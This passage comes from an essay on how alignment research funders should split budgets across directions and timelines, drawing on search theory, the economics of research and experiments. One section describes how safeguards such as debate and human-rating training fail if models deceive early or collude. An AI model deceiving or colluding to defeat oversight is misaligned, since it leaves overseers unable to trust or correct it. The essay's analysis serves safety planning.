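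Some deadlines make the rule fail badly. *A 1/2-Approximation for Pandora's Problem with Deadlines* (Qin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two boxes, each of which costs about 1 to open and has a 1% chance of holding 100. Otherwise, one holds 1 and the other is empty. The box that may be empty costs very slightly less to open, which gives it the higher reservation price, 1.01 against 1.00, so the rule opens it first. But the other box can be opened only in the first round, so the searcher loses it and gets about 0.01 on average. Opening that box first would yield an average of 1.

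Qin and colleagues also consider a common deadline that limits how many boxes can be opened. The boxes are free to open and come in two kinds, modest ones that sometimes hold a small prize and long shots that very rarely hold a huge one. The best plan is to open modest boxes until one yields a prize, then use the remaining openings on long shots. Weitzman's rule would put the long shots first. A plan that fixes the order in advance gets less than 78% of the value of the best plan, because it cannot switch to long shots as soon as a modest box yields a prize. In this example a modest box is worth three times as much on average as a long shot, so the result does not mean that safe options should always go first.

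If there is no time to wait for results, the funder has to choose all the directions at once. *Simultaneous Search* (Chade and Smith, 2006) analyses this problem for cases where only the best success counts, such as a firm racing its rivals to a new technology. Suppose the funder can back two of three directions: one has a 10% chance of being worth 100, another has a 90% chance of being worth 50, and the last is certain to be worth 48. The last two have the highest individual expected values, but as a pair their expected value is only 49.8. Pairing the certain option with the long shot raises it to 53.2, because the long shot could improve on the certain 48 by 52, while the other option could improve on it by only 2.

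In general, Chade and Smith find that the best set is riskier than the options with the highest individual values, but less risky than the options a searcher would try first if testing them one at a time. A deadline that forces the funder to choose everything at the start therefore favours somewhat safer directions, but leaves room for long shots. The funder can find the best set by picking the best single option, then repeatedly adding whichever option improves the set most.

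A funder can also stop a real project halfway. Beyhaghi and Cai describe an extension in which the searcher inspects each box in stages, paying for each stage. A version of Weitzman's rule remains optimal, with a new reservation price for each box after every stage. This gives some support to funding projects in stages, though the searcher still works on only one box at a time.

### When to spread a fixed budget

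So far each project has had a fixed cost. In practice a funder can usually give a direction more or less money, and its chance of success depends on the amount. Let *p*(*x*) be the chance that a direction succeeds if it receives *x*. If a funder divides a budget *B* equally among *N* independent directions, the chance of at least one success is

1 − [1 − *p*(*B*/*N*)]*ᴺ*.

To find the best *N*, let *x* = *B*/*N* be the grant size and define *s*(*x*) = −ln[1 − *p*(*x*)]. The chance that every direction fails is then exp[−*B* × *s*(*x*)/*x*], so the funder should choose the grant size that maximizes *s*(*x*)/*x*.

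If *p*(*x*) = 1 − exp(−*ax*), then *s*(*x*)/*x* = *a* for every grant size, and the number of directions makes no difference. Each dollar removes the same fraction of the remaining chance of failure wherever the funder spends it. Returns still diminish within each direction, since a second million raises its chance of success by less than the first did. Diminishing returns therefore justify breadth only if they set in faster than in this formula.

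They do set in faster if a direction may be wrong from the start, so that no amount of money would make it work. A minimum useful scale has the opposite effect. The table shows the chance of at least one success with a budget of 30 units under three assumptions:

- No ceiling: *p*(*x*) = 1 − exp(−0.05*x*), so enough money would make any direction succeed.
- Ceiling: each direction has a 50% chance of being wrong from the start. If it is right, it succeeds with chance 1 − exp(−0.1*x*).
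- Ceiling and start-up cost: as above, but the first 3 units in each direction pay for hiring and equipment and produce no results.

| Directions | No ceiling | Ceiling | Ceiling and start-up cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78% | 48% | 47% |
| 2 | 78% | 63% | 58% |
| 3 | 78% | 68% | 58% |
| 6 | 78% | 73% | 43% |
| 10 | 78% | 75% | 0% |

With a ceiling alone, more directions are always better, although most of the gain comes from the first few. Once the start-up cost is included, two or three directions are best and ten are useless. A funder who thinks any direction may rest on a mistake has good reason to fund more than one, but the start-up cost limits how many are worth funding.

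The choice between breadth and depth matters more when a research direction needs a minimum amount of funding to have any chance of success. Suppose each direction has a 30% chance of success with 10 units of funding and no chance with less. A funder with 30 units can support three directions and have a 66% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.7³ = 0.657). If the funder instead gives 5 units to each of six directions, none can succeed. Putting all 30 units into one direction is better only if that raises its chance of success above 66%.

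A deadline can also raise the minimum number of people a research direction needs. Two people could do ten person-years of work in five years, but a three-year deadline requires at least four people from the start. For some research, adding people does not speed up the work, so a larger budget would not help meet the deadline.

### Directions that fail together

The 66% figure assumes that the three directions are independent. Suppose instead that all three fail if a shared assumption is false, and that it has a 50% chance of being false. Each direction still has a 30% chance of success overall, so each must have a 60% chance if the assumption is true. The chance of at least one success is then 0.5 × (1 − 0.4³) = 47%.

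Adding more directions that share the assumption cannot raise the chance of at least one success above 50%, whereas two directions that do not share an assumption give 51%. A fourth direction that shares the assumption would add only 1.9 percentage points. An independent direction with a 10% chance of success would add 5.3 points, and it would be the better choice as long as its chance was above about 3.6%. A funder who ranks proposals only by their individual chance of success would reject the independent direction.

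The same arithmetic applies to safeguards when any one of them is enough to prevent harm. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) give the example of ten techniques that each fail 10% of the time. The chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion if the failures are independent, but 10% if the techniques always fail together.

Dung and Mai compared seven alignment techniques against seven conditions that might make them fail, such as sudden jumps in AI capabilities or models that learn to deceive early in training. Three of the cheapest techniques are training on human ratings, training on another AI's ratings, and using a weaker supervisor to train a stronger model. Dung and Mai found that these three share almost all their weaknesses. All three fail if models deceive early, if capabilities advance too far or too suddenly, or if judging an answer is not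 much easier than producing it.

AI debate and representation engineering complement each other better. In debate, two models argue opposite sides before a human judge, who may catch a deceptive model, but the method fails if the models collude. Representation engineering finds and changes a model's internal representations of concepts such as honesty. It does not require that models avoid colluding, but early deception could defeat it. Of the seven conditions, only dangerous generalisation from alignment training clearly threatens both, and six of the seven techniques share this weakness.

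Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory. It rests on their own judgements about each technique and includes no probability estimates. In their summary table, they mark iterated amplification as not vulnerable to deception and collusion, but in the text they say it may be prone to both. The analysis is more useful as a method than as a ranking. A funder can list the conditions under which each research direction would fail, then look for proposals that would still work under conditions where the rest of the portfolio would fail.

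### Why researchers may crowd into similar projects

Individual researchers have less reason than a funder to pursue independent directions. Suppose two teams work on a familiar direction with a 40% chance of success, using methods so similar that they succeed or fail together. If they are equally likely to be first, each has a 20% chance of getting the credit. If one team moved to an unusual, independent direction with a 20% chance of success, the chance that somebody succeeds would rise from 40% to 52%, but that team's own chance of getting the credit would not rise.

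But the move would lower the moving team's chance of getting the credit from 20% to 16% and raise its rival's from 20% to 36%. The team would benefit only if the unusual direction had more than a 25% chance of success. Everyone else would benefit from any chance above zero, as long as the move cost nothing extra, because the second team adds nothing by staying in the same direction as the first.

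Dasgupta and Maskin (1987), in *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios*, prove a more general version of this result. In their model, society benefits only from the best result and the winner gets the whole reward. If a team chooses a project less like its rival's, the rival is more likely to succeed when the team fails. Society gains from this but the team does not, so competing teams choose projects that are too similar. Dasgupta and Maskin argue that credit for being first creates much the same incentive in science as patents do in industry.

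Teams can crowd into a very risky direction, so crowding is not the same as excessive caution. Dasgupta and Maskin find that, in many cases, the competition that causes crowding also leads teams to choose projects with too wide a spread of possible results. As an exception to the case for diversity, a single large project may be better than several small ones if projects become much more productive as they grow.

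*The Division of Cognitive Labor* (Kitcher, 1990) reaches a more hopeful conclusion about competition. In its example, a community of chemists wants to know the structure of an important molecule and can choose between two methods. Suppose there are 100 chemists, and the methods have a 50% and a 30% chance of working if enough people try them. Kitcher assumes for simplicity that they cannot both work. He gives formulas for how a method's chance of success rises as more people work on it. Under one of these, with a fairly fast rise, putting all 100 chemists on the better method gives a 50% chance of success, while splitting them 53 to 47 gives 79%.

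A prize can bring the chemists close to this split. If everyone using the successful method has an equal chance of winning, each person's chance shrinks as more people use that method, so some chemists will choose the less promising method because it has fewer competitors. In the example, they settle at about 63 to 37, which also gives about a 79% chance of success. Kitcher's chemists spread out compared with everyone using the best-looking method, while Dasgupta and Maskin's teams crowd together compared with the ideal split. Competing for a prize is therefore better than everyone using the best-looking method, but it can still leave too many people on that method.

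The prize works less well if a method needs a critical mass of people, as in Kitcher's other formula, where progress is slow until enough people have joined. Suppose each method needs 30 chemists to reach its full potential and all 100 are using the better one. Each chemist then has a 0.5% chance of winning. A chemist who switched alone would have about a 0.1% chance, so nobody switches, even though a split could raise the overall chance of success from 50% to 80%. If a laboratory of six switched together, each member's chance would rise to about 0.52%, and others would then have a reason to follow. Kitcher suggests that laboratory directors may therefore be useful, because they can move a whole group. A funder could do the same by paying for a complete team from the start.

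Using a later model, Weisberg and Muldoon (2009) found in *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor* that independent-minded "mavericks" make researchers who follow others more productive, and that a mixture of the two is ideal in many fields.

Kitcher's prize also works only if everyone can recognise a correct answer. Chemists can check a proposed structure against their measurements, but alignment researchers often disagree about whether a method has worked. They may therefore win credit for results that look convincing to their colleagues, who are likely to be more convinced by a result that rests on assumptions they already share. That would draw researchers back towards the popular directions.

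## Arguments about serial time and which timelines to plan for

Serial time is the calendar time a piece of research needs no matter how many people work on it. In the fighter-aircraft example, it was the 20 months each prototype took. Nobody has such figures for alignment research, and people who disagree about how broad it should be are often relying on different guesses about how much serial time it needs.

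One of the most pessimistic guesses comes from Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest organisations in the field. In his toy model, aligning an artificial general intelligence (AGI) takes 1,000 person-years of research. Researchers can do 900 of these in separate five-year chunks, for example with 180 people working in parallel. The other 100 fall into four chunks that each take 25 years from start to finish. Forty people could therefore do all the research in 25 years, but more people could not finish it sooner.

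Soares was answering researchers who say that their work advances AI capabilities but advances alignment more. If AGI is 26 years away, work that brings it two years closer makes the serial chunks impossible to finish, even if the field gets all 900 of the other person-years in return. His argument has four premises:

1. Some of the necessary research has a minimum duration. Soares thinks that results like general relativity, or Grothendieck's rebuilding of algebraic geometry, require somebody to withdraw for years and rework the basic concepts.
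2. Alignment needs a lot of research of this kind. Many people can observe how existing models behave, but finding the right concepts for thinking about minds is much harder to divide. Fields often grow up around slightly wrong concepts that only a new generation replaces. If alignment has to go through that cycle three times, five years will be too short however many people join.
3. Little time will be left once something close to AGI exists. Several groups will make the same discoveries, secrets will leak, and some people will press ahead regardless.
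4. The serial work is the bottleneck, so extra parallel work cannot make up for lost years.

Most of the disagreement is about the second premise. Critics point out that engineering goes much faster with more people, and that AI itself advanced without decades of conceptual groundwork. Defenders answer that engineers can work in parallel only after somebody has figured out what to build, and that alignment has not reached that stage. The quick growth of research on emergent misalignment is evidence that some useful alignment work needs little serial time, though not that such work will be enough.

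Taken literally, the toy model implies that no research plan would work within a three-year horizon, because even the five-year chunks would take too long. A funder with that horizon could either plan for the case in which Soares is wrong, since only then could research help in time, or fund efforts to slow AI down, which would give every research direction more serial time.

### Research leaders who do not "stack"

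Soares also claims that alignment researchers do not "stack", meaning that four times as many skilled researchers do not finish the job in about a quarter of the time. A newcomer able to lead research usually starts a new direction instead of speeding up an existing one. He names five such leaders, including Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, and thinks their programmes almost never help one another. Assistants and operational support might double a leader's speed. Soares tried several ways to get leaders to work in the same direction, without success. In his simplest model, every leader's path would succeed after 30 years of study, so adding a hundredth leader would not produce a solution any sooner.

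Kidd starts from much the same picture and wants more leaders. His memo cites short timelines and the value of research directions that fail for different reasons. It also argues that a field without an agreed framework needs more plans, especially for the worst case, and that new funders need knowledgeable people to run organisations and might otherwise choose worse ones. Existing organisations should stay small, it argues, because growing beyond their capacity to manage research dilutes their vision. As evidence that leaders are the bottleneck, Kidd notes that Redwood Research, an alignment laboratory, shrank partly because it could not hire or train enough research managers, and that MIRI, despite a long hiring freeze, hired five people as soon as one new leader joined.

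Soares and Kidd both accept that serial time is scarce and that good leaders tend to go their own way. They differ over what parallel work can achieve. Soares asks whether adding people would shorten a given research path, while Kidd's plan depends on whether pursuing more paths would raise the chance that one of them is short.

If every direction takes exactly 30 years, pursuing more of them doesn't bring the first success any sooner. But suppose each direction takes 30 years on average and, until it succeeds, has the same chance of succeeding every month. With *n* independent directions, the average wait for the first success is then 30/*n* years, the same as if everyone had worked on one direction and their efforts had stacked perfectly. If each direction also has a minimum duration, adding directions shortens the wait by less. The table shows the chance of at least one success within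 three years when each direction takes 30 years on average.

| Directions | No minimum | At least 2 years each | At least 3 years each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 4% | 0% |
| 10 | 63% | 30% | 0% |
| 30 | 95% | 66% | 0% |

Soares grants that real paths differ in length and that new leaders shorten the wait at least a little. The remaining question is how short the shortest promising paths could be, and neither he nor Kidd has data on that. The table also assumes the directions are independent.

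Another possible reason researchers don't build on each other's work is that nobody rewards them for it. Editors of academic journals expect authors to build on earlier work, while readers of the online forums where much alignment theory appears tend to reward new ideas. If that is the cause, a funder could get some depth by paying people to extend or check existing results. Money will help less if, as Soares believes, the cause is that each leader depends on a private intuition.

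Kidd's plan also uses up serial time, because new leaders take time to train. He thinks mentorship within a cohort is the fastest method, since mentors pass on unwritten knowledge and can warn students about predictable mistakes. He also wants students to criticise their mentors' agendas, which should keep them from all pursuing the same direction. Even so, a leader who needs two years of training has only one year left on a three-year horizon.

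### Whether timelines should affect research at all

Some researchers doubt that timelines should change what they work on. In *AGI Timelines Are Mostly Not Strategically Relevant To Alignment*, Wentworth (2022) argued that a competent team would need at most about 18 months to implement, test and deploy the best alignment idea available at the time. If AI's rapid rise is more than 18 months away, he argued, researchers should build basic understanding and look for better ideas, whether they have ten years or a hundred. He put the threshold for recruitment and mentoring at about five years, because a brilliant student may need three to five years of study before making important progress.

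A commenter called sudo replied that many ideas are worth developing only on certain timelines. Work on defining agency might help a great deal but only after years, while better methods of confining an AI might gain a few weeks, which would matter only if the danger is near. Wentworth answered that important foundational work mostly solves problems on which many approaches depend, so each advance also helps the more immediate ones. His study of abstraction began as theory about agents and later looked relevant to tools for interpreting neural networks. Less is then lost if the work is interrupted, but only when the theory produces usable by-products along the way.

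Daniel Paleka raised a different objection, that the date when dangerous AI arrives is a clue to what kind of system it will be. If it arrives soon, it will probably resemble current models, and interpretability work on those models will apply to it. If it arrives in twenty years, much of that work may be useless. Wentworth agreed that the system's design matters a great deal, but thought researchers should directly study what that design will be instead of inferring it from a date.

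Jacob Cannell thought that if AGI was less than ten years away, most of the exploratory theory behind it would already exist, and it would be unwise to start a research career that would produce nothing for five years. If AGI was less than five years away, he suggested becoming a research engineer. *Timelines ARE relevant to alignment research (timelines 2 of ?)* accepts most of Wentworth's premises but assigns a lower expected value to mentorship and to approaches that need a lot of serial time, because only five years may remain.

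Wentworth's rule has different consequences now than in 2022, when he could say that most forecasters were very confident takeoff would not come within 18 months. Eighteen months from December 2026 is June 2028, and Lifland and colleagues expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. On their forecast, timelines are relevant by Wentworth's test.

His padded estimate of 18 months may be too long, since he thought the work would probably take under six months and AI now writes much of the code. But researchers cannot tell when they have exactly six months left. If there is a 33% chance each year that time runs out, a six-month implementation that starts today has an 18% chance of finishing too late, and an 18-month one has a 45% chance. Waiting for a better idea before implementing anything is therefore risky, even for a team that can implement quickly. A field can reduce this risk by having some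 teams implement the best current ideas while others look for better ones.

### Probability and leverage

The most probable timeline is not always the best one to plan for, because the same effort may achieve much more on a less probable one. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) separates a timeline's probability from its leverage, which is how much a given effort improves the outcome if that timeline is correct. The effort's expected value is the sum of probability times leverage over all timelines.

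The note compares three scenarios, in which AI research and development is fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. In the 2027 scenario, one of today's leading American companies probably does so first, progress then accelerates sharply, and funders don't have time to spend most of their money. In the 2035 scenario, the world has had a decade to get used to AI, and China may be in the lead. In the 2045 scenario, the United States and China are about equally likely to lead, and the change is probably slower.

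Forethought also distinguishes two ways of doing good. The first is to make an AI takeover less likely, and its value is the reduction in probability multiplied by how good the future would be without a takeover. The second is to make the future better if there is no takeover, for example by preventing a coup that uses AI, and its value is that improvement multiplied by the chance of avoiding a takeover. Alignment research mostly does the first, so its leverage depends partly on how well people would handle everything else.

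The note's two authors each estimated four probabilities for a future without an AI takeover and multiplied them. The table shows both sets of estimates, separated by a slash, and the products calculated from them.

| Chance of | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extreme concentration of power | 76% / 80.1% | 80% / 86.5% | 75% / 80.1% |
| No other great catastrophe | 97% / 98.5% | 96% / 97% | 95% / 95.5% |
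| Enough people with good values in power | 57% / 16% | 65% / 19.5% | 55% / 13.7% |
| Good reflection and bargaining | 50% / 34.5% | 55% / 41.6% | 40% / 40.1% |
| Product | 0.21 / 0.044 | 0.27 / 0.068 | 0.16 / 0.042 |

By these estimates, the future is worth about 30–50% more if automation comes in 2035 than if it comes in 2027. A researcher who could lower the risk of takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario would need to lower it by 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 scenario to have the same leverage. The value of the work also depends on how likely each scenario is. If the researcher could lower the risk by one point in either scenario but thought 2027 twice as likely, work aimed at 2027 would be worth more.

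The estimate is fragile, and its authors say that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could easily have put the short scenario on top. Most of the difference between 2027 and 2035 comes from the figures for good values and good reflection, and they call some of these "illegible guesses". For 2045, one author's figures multiply to 0.16, but the note prints 0.14, which makes that scenario look somewhat worse than it should. The authors value the method more than the numbers.

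Forethought concludes that work against takeover probably has the most leverage if timelines are two to ten years. Direct work by experienced people is better aimed at the short end of that range, because they can start immediately and few others will have time to join them. The long end suits funding, because tens of billions of dollars are hard to spend effectively until new organisations and researchers are ready to use them. The effective altruism community, which pays for much of this work, has grown by 10–25% a year, and eight more years at that rate would multiply its resources two- to sixfold. For work on improving the future if there is no takeover, Forethought tentatively favours planning for timelines of more than ten years.

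These recommendations date from January 2026, when a "short" timeline of two years meant early 2028. Two years now means late 2028, and forecasts have since moved closer. A funder who accepts the newer forecasts might conclude that the greater probability of an early date outweighs the extra leverage that money would have in 2035.

### Why less likely early dates may deserve more work

Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, modelled the main reason for giving early dates more weight than their probability. He assumed that nobody knows how hard the safety problem is, so that each doubling of the total work adds about the same chance of solving it. One more unit of work then adds a chance proportional to 1/*r*, where *r* is all the work the problem will ever receive before the deadline. Calling an early arrival *S* and a late one *L*, the relative value of extra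 work on the two is

*v*(*S*)/*v*(*L*) = *p*(*S*)/*p*(*L*) × *n*(*S*)/*n*(*L*) × *r*(*L*)/*r*(*S*).

Here *p* is the probability of each case, and *n* measures how well today's work fits what the case will require. Cotton-Barratt defined "soon" as within 20 years and "later" as the following 50. Colleagues at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford gave median estimates of 0.22, 1.5 and 10 for the three ratios. The product is 3.3, so extra work on the early case was worth about three times as much as extra work on the later one, although the colleagues thought the early case less than a quarter as likely.

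In his other model, present work attracts future work, and the total grows exponentially. The late case then has longer to benefit from that growth, so the ratio falls to 0.22 × 3 = 0.66. Cotton-Barratt expected the truth to lie between the two models. The individual guesses differed so much that combining all the lowest or all the highest in the first model would give ratios from 0.12 to 153. His "soon" ran until 2035, so it covered both of Forethought's earlier scenarios.

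The reasoning applies to shorter periods too. If the total work ever done on alignment grows by 25% a year, the field will have done 4.8 times as much by year ten as by year three. An additional researcher-year would then have 4.8 times as much effect if AI arrived in year three as it would if AI arrived in year ten. But the formula leaves out serial time. A five-year project contributes almost nothing if AI arrives in year three, however neglected that possibility is.

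Delaney's *What timelines to act on* adds three reasons to act on shorter timelines. People can better predict what AI will look like in two years than in twenty. Someone who thinks catastrophe unlikely overall should expect most of the remaining danger to come from unusually fast progress. Switching from short-timeline plans to long-timeline ones is also easier than the reverse.

Delaney gives several reasons for planning on longer timelines. Many people in the field are still junior and will have more influence later, some work has to happen in sequence, and a later American government may be more open to regulation. The best futures may also need longer preparation, although longer timelines might give authoritarian states more control over AI. Someone who thinks catastrophe is very likely might also focus on longer timelines because success is possible in them.

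That last reason and the advice about fast progress can follow from the same model, though they seem to contradict each other. If a project improves the odds of success by a fifth, a 50% chance rises to 54.5%, but a 1% chance rises only to 1.2%. Working on short timelines therefore makes more sense for people who think they leave an even chance of success than for people who think they are almost hopeless, who would do more good working on other timelines.

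### Acting on a wide range of dates

In *Broad Timelines* (March 2026), Ord argued that most people should plan for neither a short timeline nor a long one, because experts disagree too much for a narrow range to be reasonable and many give wide ranges themselves. His median for transformative AI was 2038, with an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years away. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, an interview recorded in July, he still thought it was likely to be a decade away.

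Ord wants governments to hedge more against transformative AI arriving early, but suspects that people who already work on AI risk may be neglecting projects that take five years or more. His example is a book that takes about five years to have an effect. He gave a one-in-five chance that transformative AI would come first, so the book keeps 80% of its value. If somebody's best option before considering timelines takes five to ten years to have an effect, he guesses that it will still be the best about half the time after considering them.

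That calculation depends heavily on the forecast. On Halstead's August figures, there is about a 30% chance that no automated coder will exist five years from now. If a five-year project stopped being useful once an automated coder arrived, it would have to be more than three times as valuable as one that produced results immediately, compared with 1.25 times on Ord's figures. Some foundational research might be that valuable, but far fewer projects would qualify than on Ord's figures.

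Plans depend on which event a timeline forecasts, as well as on the date. Multiplier's *Timelines to what?* argues that people should plan around when the most important decisions will be made. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, assigned 15% of the importance to the years before 2029, 25% to 2029–2032, 20% to 2033–2036 and 40% to later years. By that estimate, a student who takes a two-year master's degree misses little of the important period and prepares for years that matter more. Multiplier adds that people have more leverage on short timelines, which shifts some of the weight back toward them.

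### Work that cannot wait

A common way to combine these considerations is to do short-timeline work now and long-timeline work later. Suppose AI is equally likely to arrive in three years or in six, and a funder has the same budget every year. Spending the first three years on the early case and the next three on the late case gives each case three full budgets. If the funder instead splits the money from the start, the late case gets more than the early one, because it also gets the full budget for the last three years.

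The rule fails for any direction that needs more than three years of serial time. If a theory takes five years to develop, the funder has to start within the first year to finish by year six, before knowing whether there will be that much time. Waiting until the early date has passed means giving up the theory, unless AI systems can finish it, which *Short Timelines Don’t Devalue Long Horizon Research* raises as a possibility.

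Other work is better done later. *You should delay engineering-heavy research* compares such work to launching a space probe, since one launched in 2040 could overtake one launched in 2025 because propulsion has improved. A multi-year training run begun in 2022 would not have produced a better language model than a much shorter run begun in 2024. A team should therefore postpone a large engineering project if better tools will soon make it much easier and nothing depends on having it earlier. It should not postpone a monitoring system that a company needs this year.

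In a 2014 essay, Ord had already described several of these effects for work against existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term future. He thought specific research done too early might have less than a tenth of the value it would have later, because people might work on the wrong problem. He also thought recruiting people and correcting the field's course could be worth ten times as much if done early. He was least certain about serial depth, because the business examples he knew suggested a lead time of a couple of years at most.

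Ord assumed that human-level AI was 25 to 35 years away. If it is three years away, recruitment has little time to compound, and researchers can already study systems that may resemble the dangerous ones. Both differences favour direct research now. But if the research needs only a couple of years of serial time, as in Ord's examples, much more of it can still be finished than Soares's model allows.

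Continuing the slow research directions may take few people and little money. In Soares's toy model, the serial chunks occupy only four people at a time and make up a tenth of all the labour. A field that gave most of its money to work aimed at the next three years could still fund several small theory groups throughout. This would add breadth without taking much from the large projects, if small groups are enough for theory and their members can stay with it for years.

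### What a researcher, an organisation and a field should do

A researcher has only one working life, so serial time favours depth. Somebody who spends three years on four directions in turn has nine months for each and may never reach the difficult part of any. Delaney suggests that people specialise in different timelines even if they assign the same probabilities to them. Staff at leading AI companies should mostly plan for very short timelines, because they can influence the next systems directly. A school student can do little before 2028 and should prepare for longer ones.

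An organisation can support about as many research directions as it has people able to lead them. If Soares is right that good support doubles a leader's speed, work that would take one person five years would take a team two and a half, which fits a three-year horizon. Hiring for an existing direction can therefore determine whether the work is finished in time. Once the leader has that much support, additional staff would do more under another leader. So an organisation with three leaders and thirty engineers should usually run about three directions, even if it has ten good ideas.

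A field can be broad even if each researcher in it specializes. It has enough people to pursue directions that rest on different assumptions and take different amounts of time, and it loses little if one group spends five years on a theory that is finished too late to help. A researcher can therefore choose a single direction and, based on the same beliefs, think the field should pursue dozens.

The field will not get that breadth if every researcher makes the same calculation alone. If a hundred leaders all conclude that experienced people have the most leverage on short timelines, they may all choose the same quick project. Cotton-Barratt's formula gives the value of one more unit of work, given what everyone else will do. A 3.3 to 1 advantage for work aimed at early AI arrival disappears once the total amount of that work has grown 3.3-fold, so each leader needs to know how many others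 have already switched to it.

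## Experiments on dividing a fixed budget

Laboratory experimenters can change how many choices people have left while keeping everything else the same, which nobody can do with a research field. But the tasks are much easier than research. Participants know exactly how large their budget is, can usually see their options, and get a clear score within seconds or minutes. The experiments are therefore good evidence about how people react to a known, short budget, but poor evidence about how they invent research directions or choose between them when feedback is slow or misleading.

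### One choice left or six

*Humans use directed and random exploration to solve the explore-exploit dilemma* (Wilson, Geana and colleagues, 2014) tested whether people explore more when they have longer to use what they learn. Players chose between two slot machines that paid up to 99 points, one of which paid more on average. The experimenters dictated the first four plays of every game, and the player then had either one free choice or six.

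In some games, the four dictated plays consist of one play of one machine and three of the other. Payouts from the same machine typically vary by about 8 points, so one play leaves its average uncertain by about 8 points, and three plays by about 4.6. A player with one choice left should take the machine that looks better. With six left, the less-tested machine may be worth trying even if it looks slightly worse.

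Players explored more with six choices left, in two ways. In directed exploration, they deliberately chose the less-tested machine more often. In random exploration, their choices became more variable, so they more often picked the machine with the lower average, even when they had seen both machines twice. *Separating random and deterministic sources of computational noise in explore-exploit decisions* notes that the right amount of randomness can come close to the best possible strategy, which is usually too hard to calculate.

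Comparing short and long games also shows whether people are exploring or just like novelty. Someone who just likes unfamiliar machines would choose them as often with one choice left as with many. Likewise, a funder who backs unusual ideas regardless of the deadline is not exploring in the sense used in bandit models.

### Dividing coins among many suppliers

With only two machines, players cannot choose between breadth and depth. In *Balance between breadth and depth in human many-alternative decisions* (2022), Vidal, Soto-Faraco and colleagues gave 126 people a game with 10 or 32 apricot suppliers. In each round, a player received between 2 and 32 coins, and each coin bought one apricot from any supplier. The player learned which apricots were good only after spending every coin, then ordered 100 more from one of the sampled suppliers. This task is close to the mathematical problem behind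 the square-root rule.

With two or three coins, players sampled almost as many suppliers as they had coins, but with the largest budgets they sampled only about 40% as many. They moved from breadth to depth, as the theory predicts, but more gradually than the ideal strategy, which switches abruptly.

Vidal and colleagues also varied how common good apricots were. The table shows how much the number of sampled suppliers grows when the budget quadruples, calculated from their fitted exponents. The last column covers only rounds in which the ideal player would sample fewer suppliers than there were coins.

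| Average share of good apricots | Ideal growth | Players' growth | Reward lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 3.4-fold | 3.0-fold | 8.7% |
| 50% | 2.8-fold | 2.7-fold | 2.6% |
| 75% | 2.3-fold | 2.6-fold | 2.4% |

The ideal number of suppliers grows faster than the doubling that the square-root rule would give, because these budgets are small and include the range where pure breadth is best. Players adjusted in the right direction but not far enough, so their number of suppliers grew too slowly when good apricots were rare and too quickly when they were common. Vidal and colleagues suggest that players underestimated how extreme the poor and rich settings were. If funders make the same mistake, and most alignment directions fail, they will back too few. The loss was also largest in the poor setting, where a small error does more harm because few suppliers are good.

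Players tended to give each supplier they sampled the same number of coins, although an uneven division would usually have been better. They also carried habits from one setting to the next, sampling more suppliers than was ideal after a poor setting and fewer after a rich one. Some of this effect remained in the second half of the new setting. *Fluctuations in Sequential Many-Alternative Decisions Reveal Strategies Beyond Immediate Reward Maximisation* replicated the shift from breadth to depth and the preference for more depth in richer settings.

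Judging the results was the easy part of this game, because players only had to compare counts of good and bad apricots. They chose the supplier with the best evidence in 96% of rounds. The small losses in the table therefore show that people can divide a budget sensibly when they can tell what the results mean. Alignment funders often cannot, and the experiment did not estimate how much larger their losses would be.

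### When early failure is expensive

A player lost only one coin for a bad apricot, but a researcher whose first year produces nothing may lose a grant or a job. In *Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?*, Ederer and Manso (2013) studied how such penalties affect exploration by having each player run a computerised lemonade stand for 20 periods.

In every period, the player chose a location, a recipe, a colour and a price. In a letter, the previous manager described a strategy that had worked well in the business district and admitted that he had never tried selling anywhere else. The best location was the school, but only with sweeter, cheaper, pink lemonade. A player who moved there and kept the old recipe would earn less at first.

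Ederer and Manso randomly assigned 293 of their 379 participants to five pay schemes. The table shows how often players sold outside the business district in the first ten periods, and how many were at the school at the end. In the last two rows, the final column leaves out players whose game had ended early.

| Pay scheme | Periods 1–10 outside the business district | Ended at the school |
|---|---|---|
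| Fixed wage | 60% | 60% |
| Half of all profits | 51% | 40% |
| Half of profits from periods 11–20 only | 82% | 80% |
| As above, but the game ends after period 10 if profits are low | 47% | 45% |
| As above, with compensation if the game ends early | 59% | 65% |

The first three groups had the same 20 periods, but players whose pay did not depend on first-half profits were twice as likely to finish at the school as those who earned a share of profits from the start. Players on a fixed wage also lost no pay when they failed, but they had no financial reason to search carefully. 55% of them kept careful records of what they had tried, compared with 82% of those whose pay depended on second-half profits.

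Exploring cost surprisingly little in this game, since average profits in the first ten periods were similar under these three schemes. Over all 20 periods, the players paid for the second half earned the stand more per period (111 francs, the game's currency) than those with a share of all profits (96). The profit share therefore discouraged exploration that would have paid for itself. Paying for the second half might do less good in a field where a year of exploration means a year without useful results.

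The threat of an early end removed most of the benefit, though only 13 of the 71 players under that scheme had their game cut short. Players needed to earn 800 francs in the first ten periods to continue, which they could do without leaving the business district. Ederer and Manso point out that the result depends on this threshold. The threshold also matters for staged funding, which starts many directions small and drops some at set dates. If a safe project can pass the review and an ambitious one probably can't, researchers will choose safe projects before the funder has dropped anyone. Compensation for failure helped somewhat, as the last row shows, but did not restore exploration to its level without the threat.

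Another possible explanation is that players took an unusual contract as a hint to explore. To test this, Ederer and Manso showed 70 other people both the profit share and the contract that paid for the second half, then rolled a die to assign each person one of them. Of those assigned the second-half contract, 69% finished at the school, compared with 80% in the original experiment. Hints may explain part of the effect, but with 38 people the difference could easily be chance.

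Huang, Jiang and Li (2025) registered a repeat of the experiment, *Replication of “Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?”*, with at least 379 people in China and 144 in the United States. The registry still listed it as under way in March 2026.

### Groups that share everything

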